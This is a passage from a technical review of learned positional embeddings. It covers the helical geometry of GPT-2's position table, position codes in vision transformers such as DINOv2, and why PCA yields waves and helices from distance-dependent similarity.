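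The position vectors also have fairly constant lengths. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, plots them for three sizes of GPT-2 and finds only moderate variation after the first 100 positions. He suggests this is useful because GPT-2 normalises the length of each token's vector before attention. If some position vectors were much longer than others, the same word's embedding would shrink more at those positions. Constant lengths largely prevent this if position vectors are also at right angles to token embeddings.

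Gibson reports that GPT-2's position vectors are nearly orthogonal to its token embeddings, with a maximum cosine of 0.15. This alone does not show that training separated them. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 1,024 positions, and among that many pairs of independent random 768-dimensional vectors, the largest cosine would be about 0.2. Better evidence is that the directions in which the position vectors vary most are mostly ones in which the token embeddings vary least.

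The ends of the table are also exceptions to this pattern. Position 0 lies far from the helix and has a special role in attention. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, a 2026 paper, finds that in layers 4 to 11, the first position's key points in nearly the same direction as the constant part of many heads' queries, while the keys of other positions tend to point away from that constant part. These heads therefore give more attention to the first position, whatever the text.

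Position 1,023, the last one, is also an outlier. In *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, a blog post about a much smaller model with the same number of positions, the last position's vector lies close to the origin of the PCA plot. The causal mask may explain this. No other token can attend to the last position, so its vector affects only the prediction made there. If the training text ends there, there is no next token to predict, and the vector gets no training signal.

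The post also shows that position vectors can form a helix in a shallow model, with only two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The dot products of these vectors first fall with distance and then oscillate. One proposed explanation is that a helix lets a head attend a fixed number of tokens back by applying the same rotation at every position, but GPT-2's main previous-token heads still work after the fine detail of its position table is averaged away.

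### What happens in later layers

To track position information beyond the input layer, Song and Zhong computed the position component of the hidden states at each layer, as described earlier, for four models. GPT-2 and BERT have learned position tables. BLOOM, a multilingual model, uses ALiBi, and Llama 2 uses rotary encoding, so neither has a table.

In all four models, the position component traces a continuous curve, often a spiral, and has about 9 to 13 dimensions above the noise on ordinary web text. Its size varies much more. Song and Zhong measure size as the ratio of the position component's largest singular value to that of the hidden states after subtracting their overall mean. A ratio near 1 means that position accounts for the strongest direction of variation, but not necessarily for most of the variance.

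For GPT-2, the ratio starts at 1.00 and is still 0.97 at layer 8, but falls to 0.48 at layer 11 and 0.08 at layer 12, the last layer. Song and Zhong suggest that the model no longer needs position information just before its output. In BERT, the ratio rises from 0.47 at the input to 0.98 at layer 5 and then falls to 0.60. The averages over layers are 0.30 for BLOOM and 0.14 for Llama 2.

Llama 2's position component has about 9 dimensions by Song and Zhong's main estimate. They also report its stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. On web text, this is between 1.00 and 1.05 at every depth they list between the input and the last one, so nearly all of the component lies along a single direction and any spiral is a small addition to it. GPT-2's stable rank is about 2 in most layers.

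The smooth shape also appears when the input is computer code or random tokens instead of ordinary text. Song and Zhong applied a cosine transform to the table of similarities between positions and measured how much of the table the ten lowest frequencies explain. The share was 99.5% for GPT-2 on code and 95.6% for BLOOM on random tokens. BERT, whose table contains higher-frequency waves, reached 70.2% on code.

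How smoothly the position vectors vary depends on the training data. Song and Zhong trained a four-layer transformer with a learned position table to add numbers written as digit strings. It solved more than 99% of new problems of the lengths it was trained on, but its position component was jagged, and the ten lowest frequencies explained only about half of the pattern. A model can therefore use position well without giving neighbouring positions similar vectors. In an addition problem, the digit that matters may be many places away, while the next character has a different role.

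In GPT-2, some of the smoothness in later layers may come from the causal mask. Position 101 can attend to every token that position 100 can, plus one more, so averages over the two sets are nearly equal. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) finds that this makes the vectors of nearby positions similar in models with no position signal. The same effect could contribute to the curves in BLOOM and Llama 2.

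Song and Zhong also found that the position component was nearly at right angles to the average vector of each text. Their measure of overlap was 0.05 for GPT-2 on web text, compared with about 0.1 for random vectors. The separation was much less clear for Llama 2, with an overlap of 0.19 on web text and 0.32 on Wikipedia text.

### How general is the helix?

*On Position Embeddings in BERT* calls a position table translation invariant if the similarity of two positions depends only on the offset between them, and monotonic if similarity falls as distance grows. A table whose positions form a circle is translation invariant but not monotonic, because similarity rises again as the positions come back around. Luo and Love plotted cosine similarity against distance for several families of causal language models with learned tables. The tables differ mainly in whether they are monotonic.

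| Model | Training text | Similarity as distance grows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | Web pages | Oscillates |
| OPT 350M | General text | Oscillates, much like GPT-2 |
| OPT 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B | General text | No clear oscillation |
| Galactica, smaller models | Academic papers | Oscillates |
| Galactica 6.7B | Academic papers | Close to a steady decline |
| CodeParrot 110M | Python code | Oscillates, but unlike GPT-2 |
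| CodeParrot 1.5B | Python code | Differs from the 110M model and from GPT-2 |

Model size does not explain the pattern. The 350-million-parameter OPT model oscillates, but the next smaller and next larger OPT models do not. CodeParrot has GPT-2's architecture, so Luo and Love attribute its different pattern to the training data. But there is only one trained model of each size, and the developers may have changed other settings between sizes. Separating these causes would require training the same model several times. Luo and Love doubt that the waves reflect the structure of text, because the peaks fall at different distances in different models.

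The helix varies even among GPT-2 models. Of nine models, four from OpenAI and five retrained at Stanford, eight have a clear helix. The exception is OpenAI's largest, GPT-2 XL, whose plot is only slightly helical, although its cosines still oscillate. The Stanford helices have more turns and are less smooth than OpenAI's.

Smaller models trained by independent authors also give mixed results. Luo and Love trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on neuroscience articles. Similarity between position vectors falls weakly over the first 450 tokens, goes below zero and then returns to zero. They report the same weak decline for models trained on forward, backward and permuted text. Most neighbouring tokens in the permuted text were not neighbours in the article, so the closeness of related words cannot fully explain why nearby positions get similar vectors.

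Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, trained a model with 89 million parameters and 256 positions on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. After training, the values in each column of the position table varied gradually along the sequence, and the cosine similarity between two positions' embeddings declined with the distance between them. He reports no helix, though he did not run PCA. A wave with a period of several hundred tokens would not complete a cycle in 256 positions, so this result does not rule out the slow waves found in GPT-2.

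Studies of models trained on language therefore commonly find that nearby positions have similar vectors. These vectors often form a helix, but not in every model.

Most current language models have no position table. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, for example, use rotary encoding (Luo and Love). *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) looked for an equivalent in Llama's hidden states, averaged over 64 book passages and the middle layers. The early positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud of later ones, and the pattern disappeared after the first few principal components. In GPT-2, the same method showed a clear pattern in every pair of the first six components. Ning and colleagues could not tell whether Llama's tail comes from the rotary encoding or from later tokens averaging over more of the preceding text.

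## What the position tables of image models look like

The position table of a vision transformer is easier to interpret than those of GPT-2 and BERT. The model has no causal mask, and every image of the training size fills the whole grid, so each training step updates every row.

### The row-and-column pattern

Dosovitskiy and colleagues plotted the position table of ViT-L/32, a large model that splits a 224 by 224 pixel image into 7 rows of 7 patches, each 32 pixels wide. Each tile in their figure shows the cosine similarity between one patch's position vector and all the others, laid out on the grid. Patches in the same row or column have similar vectors, and closer patches tend to have more similar ones, so the tiles show a cross whose arms fade with distance. Unlike the 3 by 3 example table, this table therefore records the order of the rows and columns.

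The model receives the patches as a flat list. Patches 7 and 8 are neighbours in that list, but in the image patch 7 ends the first row and patch 8 starts the second. Patches 1 and 8 are seven places apart in the list but touch in the image. The table reflects the patches' positions in the image; if it reflected their order in the list, patches 7 and 8 would have similar vectors. The model must therefore have learned the second dimension from the training images.

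*Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022) includes code for a similar plot of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The code computes the dot product of every pair of position vectors and shows the results as a single image of 196 by 196 cells. The image has a bright main diagonal and other diagonals parallel to it, which Gosthipaty and Paul interpret as a sinusoidal pattern close to the formula of Vaswani and colleagues.

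A table without waves can also produce this plot. Vertical neighbours are 14 places apart in the list, so any table that gives them similar vectors will produce a bright diagonal 14 places from the main one. A table built only from row and column vectors does this without any sinusoid. The main diagonal is also uninformative because it holds each vector's squared length and would be bright even for random vectors. Dosovitskiy and colleagues provide better evidence for waves, since they sometimes saw a sinusoidal pattern in tables for larger grids.

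A cross-shaped similarity pattern also doesn't match straight-line distance. If the cross has strong arms, a patch four columns to the right can have a more similar vector than a patch two columns to the right and two rows down, although the second patch is closer. Chu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer*, point out that an ordinary learned table has no constraint on distances between nearby patches. They add a loss term that pulls distances between position vectors towards straight-line distances on the grid, and report that this method and a related rotary encoding improve recognition on five datasets, including small photographs, satellite images and retinal scans. Ordinary training may therefore leave some useful geometry unlearned, at least on datasets like these.

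*Weierstrass Positional Encoding for Vision Transformers* also argues that learned tables lack geometric constraints, and illustrates this with attention from the central patch in two untrained models. Attention falls off smoothly with distance in the model that uses the paper's formula, and looks like noise in the one with a learnable table. Because neither model has been trained, the comparison doesn't show what a table learns. For fine-tuning, the paper keeps the trained position vectors because they already encode useful spatial patterns, and blends them with its formula through a learned weight.

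### Does a built-in grid help?

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tested whether a model benefits from information about the patches' two-dimensional positions. They trained versions of ViT-B/16 with different position signals and measured each version's ImageNet accuracy with a linear classifier fitted to five examples per class.

| Position signal | Added once, at the input | Separate table in every layer | Same table in every layer |
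|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – | – |
| One vector per patch (1D) | 64.2% | 64.0% | 64.3% |
| Row and column vectors (2D) | 64.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Relative offset | 64.0% | – | – |

The 2D version learns a vector of 384 numbers for each row and each column, and joins a patch's row and column vectors to form its position vector. This design guarantees a row-plus-column table. The 2D version has 10,752 trainable numbers for the patches, compared with 150,528 in the ordinary table, but models using either are about equally accurate. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' explanation is that the ordinary table already learns the layout of the image.

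That explanation is plausible, but the task may simply require little information about position. Removing the position signal lowers accuracy by less than three percentage points. The relative version also reached 64.0% even though it uses offsets in the flat list, which are imprecise. An offset of 7 can mean seven patches to the right or one row down and seven patches to the left, and on a 14 by 14 grid the two are almost equally common (98 pairs and 91 pairs). The three ways of using the 1D table differ by up to 0.3 points, so differences of that size between encodings mean little without repeated runs.

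Another reason, according to Dosovitskiy and colleagues, is that a 14 by 14 grid is small enough for any of these methods to learn. A model that treated each pixel as a token would have to learn the relations among 50,176 positions, and a built-in grid might help it more.

They also found that the pattern in the table depends on training hyperparameters (settings chosen before training). The details of one model's similarity map may therefore reflect its training as well as the structure of images.

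### From the table to the hidden states

Adding position vectors again in every layer brought no clear gain, possibly because the vectors added at the input remain in the residual stream for as long as they are useful. One can check this by tracking the position component (the average hidden state at each position minus the overall average) from layer to layer.

Even at the input, this component differs slightly from the table. If $p_i$ is the position vector of patch $i$ and $\bar x_i$ is the average patch embedding found there, then

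$$\mathrm{pos}_i = (p_i - \bar p) + (\bar x_i - \bar x),$$

where $\bar p$ and $\bar x$ are averages over all positions. The second term comes from the content of the images.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* uses 5,000 ImageNet images to follow the position component through the 12 layers of two models, a ViT-B/16 trained with labels and a DINOv2-B/14 trained without them. The DINOv2 model uses a 16 by 16 grid of patches and has four "register" tokens, which do not correspond to any part of the image. At each layer, the paper applies PCA to the position components and plots the first three directions.

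In DINOv2, the positions form a nearly flat sheet at every layer, and neighbouring patches stay next to each other. In the supervised model, the sheet collapses to nearly a line by layer 5.

The model may still encode both coordinates after this collapse. Suppose the positions formed a perfect grid, but with columns spaced a tenth as far apart as rows. The row direction would hold 99% of the variance and the plot would look like a line, but every patch would still have its own point and the columns would still be in order. Probes can still decode position from the supervised model after the collapse, which supports this interpretation.

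The line may not represent a coordinate, because the position component also includes the usual content at each position. The main object in ImageNet photographs is often near the middle, so a difference between central and outer patches could look like a one-dimensional position code. Repeating the analysis on images with shuffled patches would help separate position from content.

The probes in this study are linear classifiers that predict the exact patch. In both models, their accuracy falls from nearly perfect in the early layers to about 20% in the deepest ones, but it stays high longer in DINOv2, especially in layers 5 to 8. The paper scores each probe on the tokens used to fit it, which can inflate accuracy. But probes on the content component performed at chance under the same procedure, so the inflation is probably small.

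An accuracy of 20% is far above chance, which is about 0.4% for 256 patches, and is compatible with the hidden states locating each patch to within about one patch. Suppose the positions are evenly spaced on a flat 16 by 16 sheet, and differences in image content shift each hidden state at random, with a standard deviation of 0.93 patch widths along each axis. Choosing the nearest position would then be right about 20% of the time, and most of the wrong answers would be close. Reporting the average error in rows and columns would show whether this happens in the deepest layers.

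The paper also correlates the hidden states of different layers. Removing the position component makes DINOv2's early and late layers much less alike but barely changes the correlations in the supervised model. The paper concludes that a position code that persists across layers makes DINOv2's layers look more similar than their content is. That is probably part of the explanation, but the content component also lacks the overall mean, and removing a shared mean can lower correlations too.

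### Two accounts of DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) also studied DINOv2-B with registers in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, using a million images. At each layer, they fitted a linear classifier to predict a token's position and took its weight vectors, one for each position, as the model's position code. Averaging the hidden states at each position gave much the same result. This check matters because a classifier can give large weights to directions in which the hidden states vary little, so its weights could overstate the number of dimensions in use.

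In the early layers, the position code has many dimensions and the classifier identifies the exact patch almost perfectly. The number of dimensions falls with depth to about two. The classifier can decode exact position up to layer 8, after which its accuracy drops sharply.

This can be reconciled with the sheet that *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* finds at every layer, because the sheet appears in a plot of only three principal components, while a measure of rank also counts the others. The early code may consist of a sheet in the leading components and many further components that distinguish individual patches. If those further components fade with depth, the rank falls but the plot still shows the sheet. On this reading, DINOv2 loses only fine detail about position.

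The loss of dimensions also helps to explain the drop in accuracy, though two dimensions are enough for a linear classifier in principle. If the classifier gives position $i$ the score

$$2\,p_i \cdot h - \lVert p_i \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $p_i$ now stands for the position component at that layer, the highest score goes to the position nearest to $h$. Without noise, this is always the right one. But 256 points on a sheet have close neighbours, and a small change in image content can move a hidden state from one to the next. In many dimensions, every point can be far from all the others.

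Fel and colleagues found further signs of a coarse position code near the output. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary. Three of its 32,000 features are weakly active across the whole dataset and indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Mannes and colleagues, by contrast, looked near the input of a supervised ViT-B and found features that mostly cover just one or two adjacent rows or columns.

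Position is not the main difference between the patches of a single image either. When Fel and colleagues applied PCA to one image at a time, the position code matched roughly the third to fifth components. Researchers often illustrate DINOv2 by colouring each patch according to its first three components, which gives smooth maps that follow the outlines of objects. In Fel and colleagues' example, the map stays smooth after they remove the position directions, so the smoothness of such a map is not evidence of a position code.

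### What varies between models

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* attributes the difference between its two models to training. This is plausible, because a supervised model predicts the label from its class token, so its patch tokens don't need to keep precise positions through the last layer. DINOv2 is trained partly to predict the features of hidden patches, for which location matters. But the two models also differ in patch size and in the use of registers, and comparing one model of each kind cannot separate these causes.

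In a wider comparison, Shi and colleagues took two overlapping crops of the same image, offset horizontally by one to three patches, and compared the vectors of patches that contain identical pixels. These patches have different position signals in the two crops, so a model whose features depend strongly on position should give them less similar vectors.

| Model | Training | Position signal | Similarity, offset 1 | Similarity, offset 3 |
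|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | Absolute | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| CLIP | Images paired with text | Absolute | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| DINO | No labels | Absolute | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| DINOv2 | No labels | Absolute | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DINOv3 | No labels | Rotary | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The cosine levels are hard to compare across models because a component shared by all of a model's vectors raises every cosine. The fall from an offset of one to an offset of three is more informative. DINOv2 has the largest fall, 0.15, of the eight models with absolute encodings that Shi and colleagues tested, which fits the finding that it preserves its grid. The older DINO also learned without labels, but its fall is only 0.02, so the absence of labels does not by itself explain DINOv2's larger fall. Shi and colleagues attribute all of the change to position, but some of it may come from the crops' different surroundings,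 which reach the shared patches through attention.

DINOv3 has no position table, yet its similarity falls by 0.27. *INSID3* (2026) also found that DINOv3's features depend more on position than DINOv2's. It removed the positional part of both models' features and used the rest to match corresponding points across photographs, such as the same body part on two animals. The share of correct matches rose by at most 0.3 percentage points for DINOv2 but substantially for DINOv3. A strong position pattern in a model's output therefore does not imply a learned table at its input. *What DINO saw* suggests that DINOv3's developers chose rotary encoding to keep position out of the features, but if so, the choice did not achieve this.

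Patch size and image resolution determine how much of a pattern a table can show. At 224 by 224 pixels, patches of 32, 16 and 14 pixels give grids 7, 14 and 16 patches wide. A slow wave easy to see across 16 columns may look like a simple gradient across 7. This could be why Dosovitskiy and colleagues noticed sinusoidal patterns only in larger grids.

Stretching a position table to fit larger images can smooth it considerably. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/16 on images of 512 by 512 pixels, they stretched its grid from 14 by 14 to 32 by 32. The average of two unrelated vectors of equal length has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a random table stretched to twice its width would show clear local structure. Anyone looking for a learned grid should therefore use the table from before the stretch, or compare the stretched table with a random one stretched in the same way.

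*Weierstrass Positional Encoding* points out that interpolation also blurs rapid changes between neighbouring vectors. If an input table resembles the early layers of DINOv2, interpolation would preserve the broad sheet but lose some of the detail that distinguishes individual patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their models further after interpolating the table, so the models' good accuracy does not show that the interpolated vectors worked before that training.

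Stretching the table measurably harms some models. *Window Attention is Bugged* (2023) examines Hiera and ViTDet, two image models with window attention, in which a patch attends only to others in the same small block of the grid. If the windows are 8 patches wide and the table grows from 16 columns to 32, the new window boundary between columns 8 and 9 gets vectors from around the old column 4, which was in the middle of a window. Vectors that were trained for one place in a window therefore end up in another. The paper proposes an absolute embedding designed around the windows, which fixed the problem in Hiera and improved speed and accuracy in ViTDet. A table from such a model could also contain a pattern that repeats with the width of the window, which would reflect the architecture rather than the images.

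## Why position vectors tend to form waves and helices

Models trained on very different data produce position tables with the same few shapes: waves, circles, helices and curved sheets. Most of these shapes arise when the similarity of two position vectors depends only on the distance between the positions. PCA then produces waves even if the model doesn't use them, so the shapes are weaker evidence of how the model represents position.

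### How distance turns into waves

Imagine that $n$ positions lie on a ring, so that position $n$ is next to position 1. Collect the dot products of their vectors in a matrix $G$, and suppose that $G_{st} = g(s-t)$, where $g$ takes the same value in both directions around the ring. Now multiply $G$ by a wave that completes $k$ cycles around the ring, with $\omega = 2\pi k/n$:

$$\sum_t g(s-t)\cos\omega t = \sum_u g(u)\cos\omega(s-u) = \Big(\sum_u g(u)\cos\omega u\Big)\cos\omega s.$$

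The sine terms cancel because $g$ is symmetric, so $G$ only multiplies the wave by a constant. The wave is therefore an eigenvector of $G$, and a sine wave of the same frequency is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

A PCA plot shows these eigenvectors. The coordinate of position $t$ on a principal component is the $t$-th entry of an eigenvector of $G$ (computed after subtracting the mean vector), multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. Each frequency therefore contributes a cosine component and a sine component of equal variance, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

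Positions in a text lie on a line with two ends. $G$ is still constant along its diagonals, but its eigenvectors are only close to the waves above, and the ends break up the pairs. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work out the case in which similarity falls off as $e^{-|x-y|/\sigma}$ along a line from $-1$ to $1$. The $m$-th component is then a single wave with between $m$ and $m+1$ half-cycles, alternately a sine and a cosine about the middle. Its amplitude is

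$$a_m = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_m^2}},$$

where $k_m$ is the wave's angular frequency. Slower waves have more variance, so the first two components draw an open arch instead of a circle.

A helix needs two components with the same frequency, so this kind of similarity does not produce one. But a helix must appear, even on a line with ends, if the distance $\lVert p_s - p_t\rVert$ depends only on $s-t$, neighbouring vectors are similar, and the vectors fill exactly three dimensions. The first condition means that moving every position one step along preserves all the distances, so a single rigid motion of the whole space carries each $p_t$ to $p_{t+1}$. With a suitable choice of origin, any rigid motion consists of rotations in separate planes, possibly some reflections, and a shift along a direction that the rotations leave unchanged. Repeating it traces circles plus a steady drift.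 The similarity of neighbouring vectors rules out reflections, and three dimensions allow only one circle and one drift, which together make a helix.

Three principal components account for about 90% of the variance in the smallest GPT-2's position embeddings. The helix would follow from this low dimension if the distance between two position vectors also depends only on the offset between their positions. This does not explain why trained embeddings have those two properties.

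On a grid of patches, the same calculation gives waves that run across the image. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar result for physical systems on lattices of any dimension. If similarity falls with distance, the first two components are the slowest waves, one completing about half a cycle from left to right and the other about half a cycle from top to bottom. Plotting one against the other gives a slightly distorted map of the grid, much like the sheet in DINOv2.

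A table built from row and column vectors is a special case because its similarity is a sum $a(\Delta r) + b(\Delta c)$, so no component needs to vary along both the rows and the columns. Similarity that depends on straight-line distance also produces components that vary in both directions at once. Looking for those components would be a way to tell a cross-shaped pattern from a round one.

### Do the theorems about words apply to positions?

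Karkada and colleagues wanted to explain why language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve. They start from simple word embedding models, which learn only from how often two words occur near each other. An earlier result shows that the principal components of such embeddings are the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with entries

$$\frac{q_{ij} - q_iq_j}{\tfrac12(q_{ij}+q_iq_j)},$$

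where $q_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $q_i$ is the probability of word $i$. In English text, the value for two months depends mostly on the interval between them. The matrix is therefore nearly constant along its diagonals, and the months form a circle.

The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, because many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", depend on the season. They also found similar shapes inside large language models, although their theorems do not cover those models.

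The theorem predicts no structure if it is applied literally to a position table. If every training sequence has the full length, each pair of positions occurs together exactly once per sequence, so the co-occurrence matrix is uniform. Extending the result to position tables requires three further assumptions.

A statistic that depends only on the offset between two positions has to replace co-occurrence. A natural candidate is how well the tokens at those positions predict each other. It is reasonable to assume that this depends only on offset when text is cut at arbitrary points.

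The explanation also requires training to make the dot products of position vectors follow that statistic, which is much harder to justify. If we ignore normalisation, we can multiply every vector in the residual stream by the same invertible matrix and adjust the weights to compensate. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged but can change the dot products of its position vectors. The model's predictions therefore cannot determine the geometry of its position table, so the starting values and the training algorithm have to favour one geometry over the others.

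Finally, the ends of the sequence and the causal mask must not matter much. They clearly matter near the start of GPT-2's position-embedding table, where position 0 lies far from the helix.

But the symmetry need not come from co-occurrence. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a one-layer attention model to output the largest number so far in a sequence. They drew the numbers independently from 1 to 1,000, so no two numbers occurred together more often than any other two. The number embeddings still formed a curve with approximate translation symmetry, which Hindupur and colleagues could not explain.

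They also replaced parts of one number's embedding with the corresponding parts of a larger number's. Replacing the part along the first principal component made the model treat the original number as the maximum for longer, at 40% of the positions where this could happen. Replacing everything else made the model output the larger number instead, at 92% of positions. Different parts of the same curve therefore had different effects on the model, which an explanation of the curve's shape would not have revealed.

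Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory from shifts to any group of symmetries. They prove that if the co-occurrence statistics stay the same under a group, the embeddings consist of entries of the group's irreducible representations, the basic building blocks of its matrix representations. For shifts around a ring, these entries are sines and cosines. The prediction for months matches trained embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels. For the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, where the symmetries are transposition and inversion, the average similarity is 0.98.

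These theorems need symmetries that can move any item to any other item's position. A line with ends lacks them because a shift pushes the last position off the end, so only reversal is left. Reversal implies that each component is symmetric or antisymmetric about the middle (unless two components have equal variance), which is a much weaker property than being a wave. A square grid of patches has eight symmetries, the rotations and reflections of a square. If similarity respected all eight, the slowest horizontal and vertical waves would have equal variance. But photographs have a top and a bottom, so there is little reason to expect a trained position table to have all eight symmetries.

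### Waves without oscillation

PCA also draws waves from a random walk, in which nothing oscillates. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derive their exact shape. With many more dimensions than steps, the coordinate of step $t$ on component $k$, and that component's share of the variance, are

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\cos\frac{\pi k t}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2},$$

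where $\lambda_k$ is the component's eigenvalue. The first three components hold 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure that two cosine waves of different frequency trace together. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

The random-walk explanation is a special case of the symmetry argument. In many dimensions, the steps of a random walk are nearly at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between two points is proportional to the number of steps between them and, as in the symmetry argument, depends only on their offset.

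The overlap is even greater for a random walk with a pull towards the origin, $x_t = (1-\alpha)x_{t-1} + \xi_t$, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyse. Once the walk is stationary, the cosine similarity of two points is $(1-\alpha)^{|s-t|}$, the same exponential decline that Karkada and colleagues assume. Such a walk is indistinguishable in a PCA plot from embeddings that learned this similarity from text.

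Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) makes the point for smooth data in general. In a commentary on it, Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explain that smooth signals and signals shifted in time both produce oscillating components. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of shifts. Suppose that every neuron follows the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, but neuron $i$ follows it with a small shift $\tau_i$. Then

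$$z(t+\tau_i) \approx z(t) + \tau_i z'(t),$$

and the leading components resemble the signal and its derivatives. Those look like successively faster waves, although each neuron only rises and falls once. A position table in which every column contained a single bump, each in a slightly different place, would have the same effect.

The rows of a position embedding table start as independent random draws, so training has to produce even the smoothness that a random walk along the sequence would have. The random walk is useful mainly as a baseline for PCA plots, not as a description of how the table forms.

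### Is the oscillation in GPT-2 real?

The most direct test uses raw cosine similarities instead of PCA. The similarities between GPT-2's position vectors oscillate with distance, unlike those of a high-dimensional random walk. A random walk confined to a few directions could curl back on itself by chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation here because eight of nine GPT-2 models have a clear helix.

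Another test is to look for matched pairs of components. The components of a random walk are waves of half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on. Each frequency appears only once, and the second component has 2.25 times the variance of the third. A circle produces two components with the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. If the circle completes at least one and a half turns, the variances of the two components differ by roughly a fifth at most.

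The drift of a helix complicates this test. Over a sequence with $c$ full turns, the correlation between a steady drift and a sine wave centred on the middle has magnitude of about $0.78/c$. With two turns that is 0.39, enough for PCA to mix the drift with the sine. It is therefore better to check whether any two directions within the leading three dimensions trace a circle than to inspect the components one by one.

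Neither the published variance figure nor the Fourier spectrum clearly distinguishes the smallest GPT-2's position vectors from a random walk. Three components hold 90% of the vectors' variance, which is not far from the random walk's 83%. The spectrum has no fast waves, but a random walk also has most of its variance in slow waves. ALBERT's position vectors differ more clearly from a random walk, because one of their sine-cosine pairs completes 49 cycles, and a random walk would have almost no variance at that frequency.

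Some models show no clear oscillation. In Halvdansson's small model trained on children's stories, similarity between position vectors declined with distance. PCA would probably produce waves from those vectors too, but the waves would reflect only how smoothly the vectors change with position.

If GPT-2's oscillation is real, similarity that only declines with distance cannot explain it. A commenter on the blog post *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* suggests that a helix would make sense if something pushed the position vectors towards constant length. The idea is that a straight line of well-separated points soon moves far from the origin, so the line has to bend. The fairly stable lengths that Gibson reports fit this suggestion.

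Constant length makes the similarity oscillate only if the curve is confined to a few dimensions. In high dimensions, the walk with a pull towards the origin settles at a nearly constant distance from it, but the similarity between its points never oscillates because the walk can always move in a new direction. Training might keep position in a few dimensions to leave the others free for content, but that is a guess.

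### What does training have to learn?

The argument so far assumes that the table has a certain symmetry. Cirrincione instead tries to derive the table's geometry from the training loss. His separation theorem states that the best table never gives two positions the same vector, but the published proof has a gap.

The proof supposes that positions $i$ and $j$ share a vector $p$ and tries to show that moving the two apart would lower the loss. This works if the loss has different gradients at the two positions. Cirrincione writes the difference as

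$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c_k\,(x_k+p)\Big]M^\top,$$

where $x_k$ is the embedding of the token at position $k$ and $c_k$ combines derivatives of the loss with respect to attention scores. He then replaces $\mathbb{E}[c_kx_k]$ with $\mathbb{E}[c_k]\,\mathbb{E}[x_k]$. That is valid only if the two are uncorrelated, but $c_k$ depends on the tokens. If both equal $+1$ half the time and $-1$ the other half, always together, the average product is 1 and the product of the averages is 0. The last step also assumes that a sum of several vectors cannot cancel, without showing why.

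For classification, a shorter argument still proves the conclusion. If two positions share a vector and the model has no causal mask, swapping their tokens does not change what the class token receives, so the prediction and the loss stay the same. The theorem assumes that such a swap raises the expected loss, so the two positions must have different vectors. This argument does not need the theorem's other conditions, such as a different mix of tokens at each position.

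Cirrincione's experiment adds little support, because the random starting values had already separated the position vectors. In a BERT model trained from scratch, the smallest distance between two of them was 0.70 before training and changed by less than 1% afterwards.

His monotonicity conjecture goes further and concerns order. It uses the Hellinger distance between the token distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ at two positions,

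$$d_H(\mu,\nu) = \Big(\sum_v \big(\sqrt{\mu(v)}-\sqrt{\nu(v)}\big)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If this distance grows with the number of steps between positions, the conjecture says, so does the distance between their vectors in the best table. Cirrincione offers a proof for a simplified regime in which the attention weights barely change during training. It derives a bound

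$$\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert \le C\,d_H(\mu_i,\mu_j)$$

and concludes that the pair with the larger Hellinger distance also has the larger vector distance. This does not follow from upper bounds. With $C=1$ and Hellinger distances of 0.2 and 0.5, vector distances of 0.2 and 0.1 satisfy both bounds but are in the wrong order.

The bound is implausible for ordinary language models in any case. Text cut at arbitrary points has nearly the same token distribution at every position, so the bound would push all the position vectors together, but a model that uses those vectors to tell word order needs them to differ.

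Cirrincione tests the conjecture on sentences from SST-2, a sentiment dataset, by counting how often the nearer of two positions has the more distant vector. This happens about 50% of the time in a random table and 25.4% of the time in a pre-trained BERT. The rate is 22.0% for an encoding built to reproduce the Hellinger distances exactly, so those distances must themselves be out of order 22.0% of the time. The conjecture's premise is therefore false for this dataset, and the experiment cannot confirm the conjecture.

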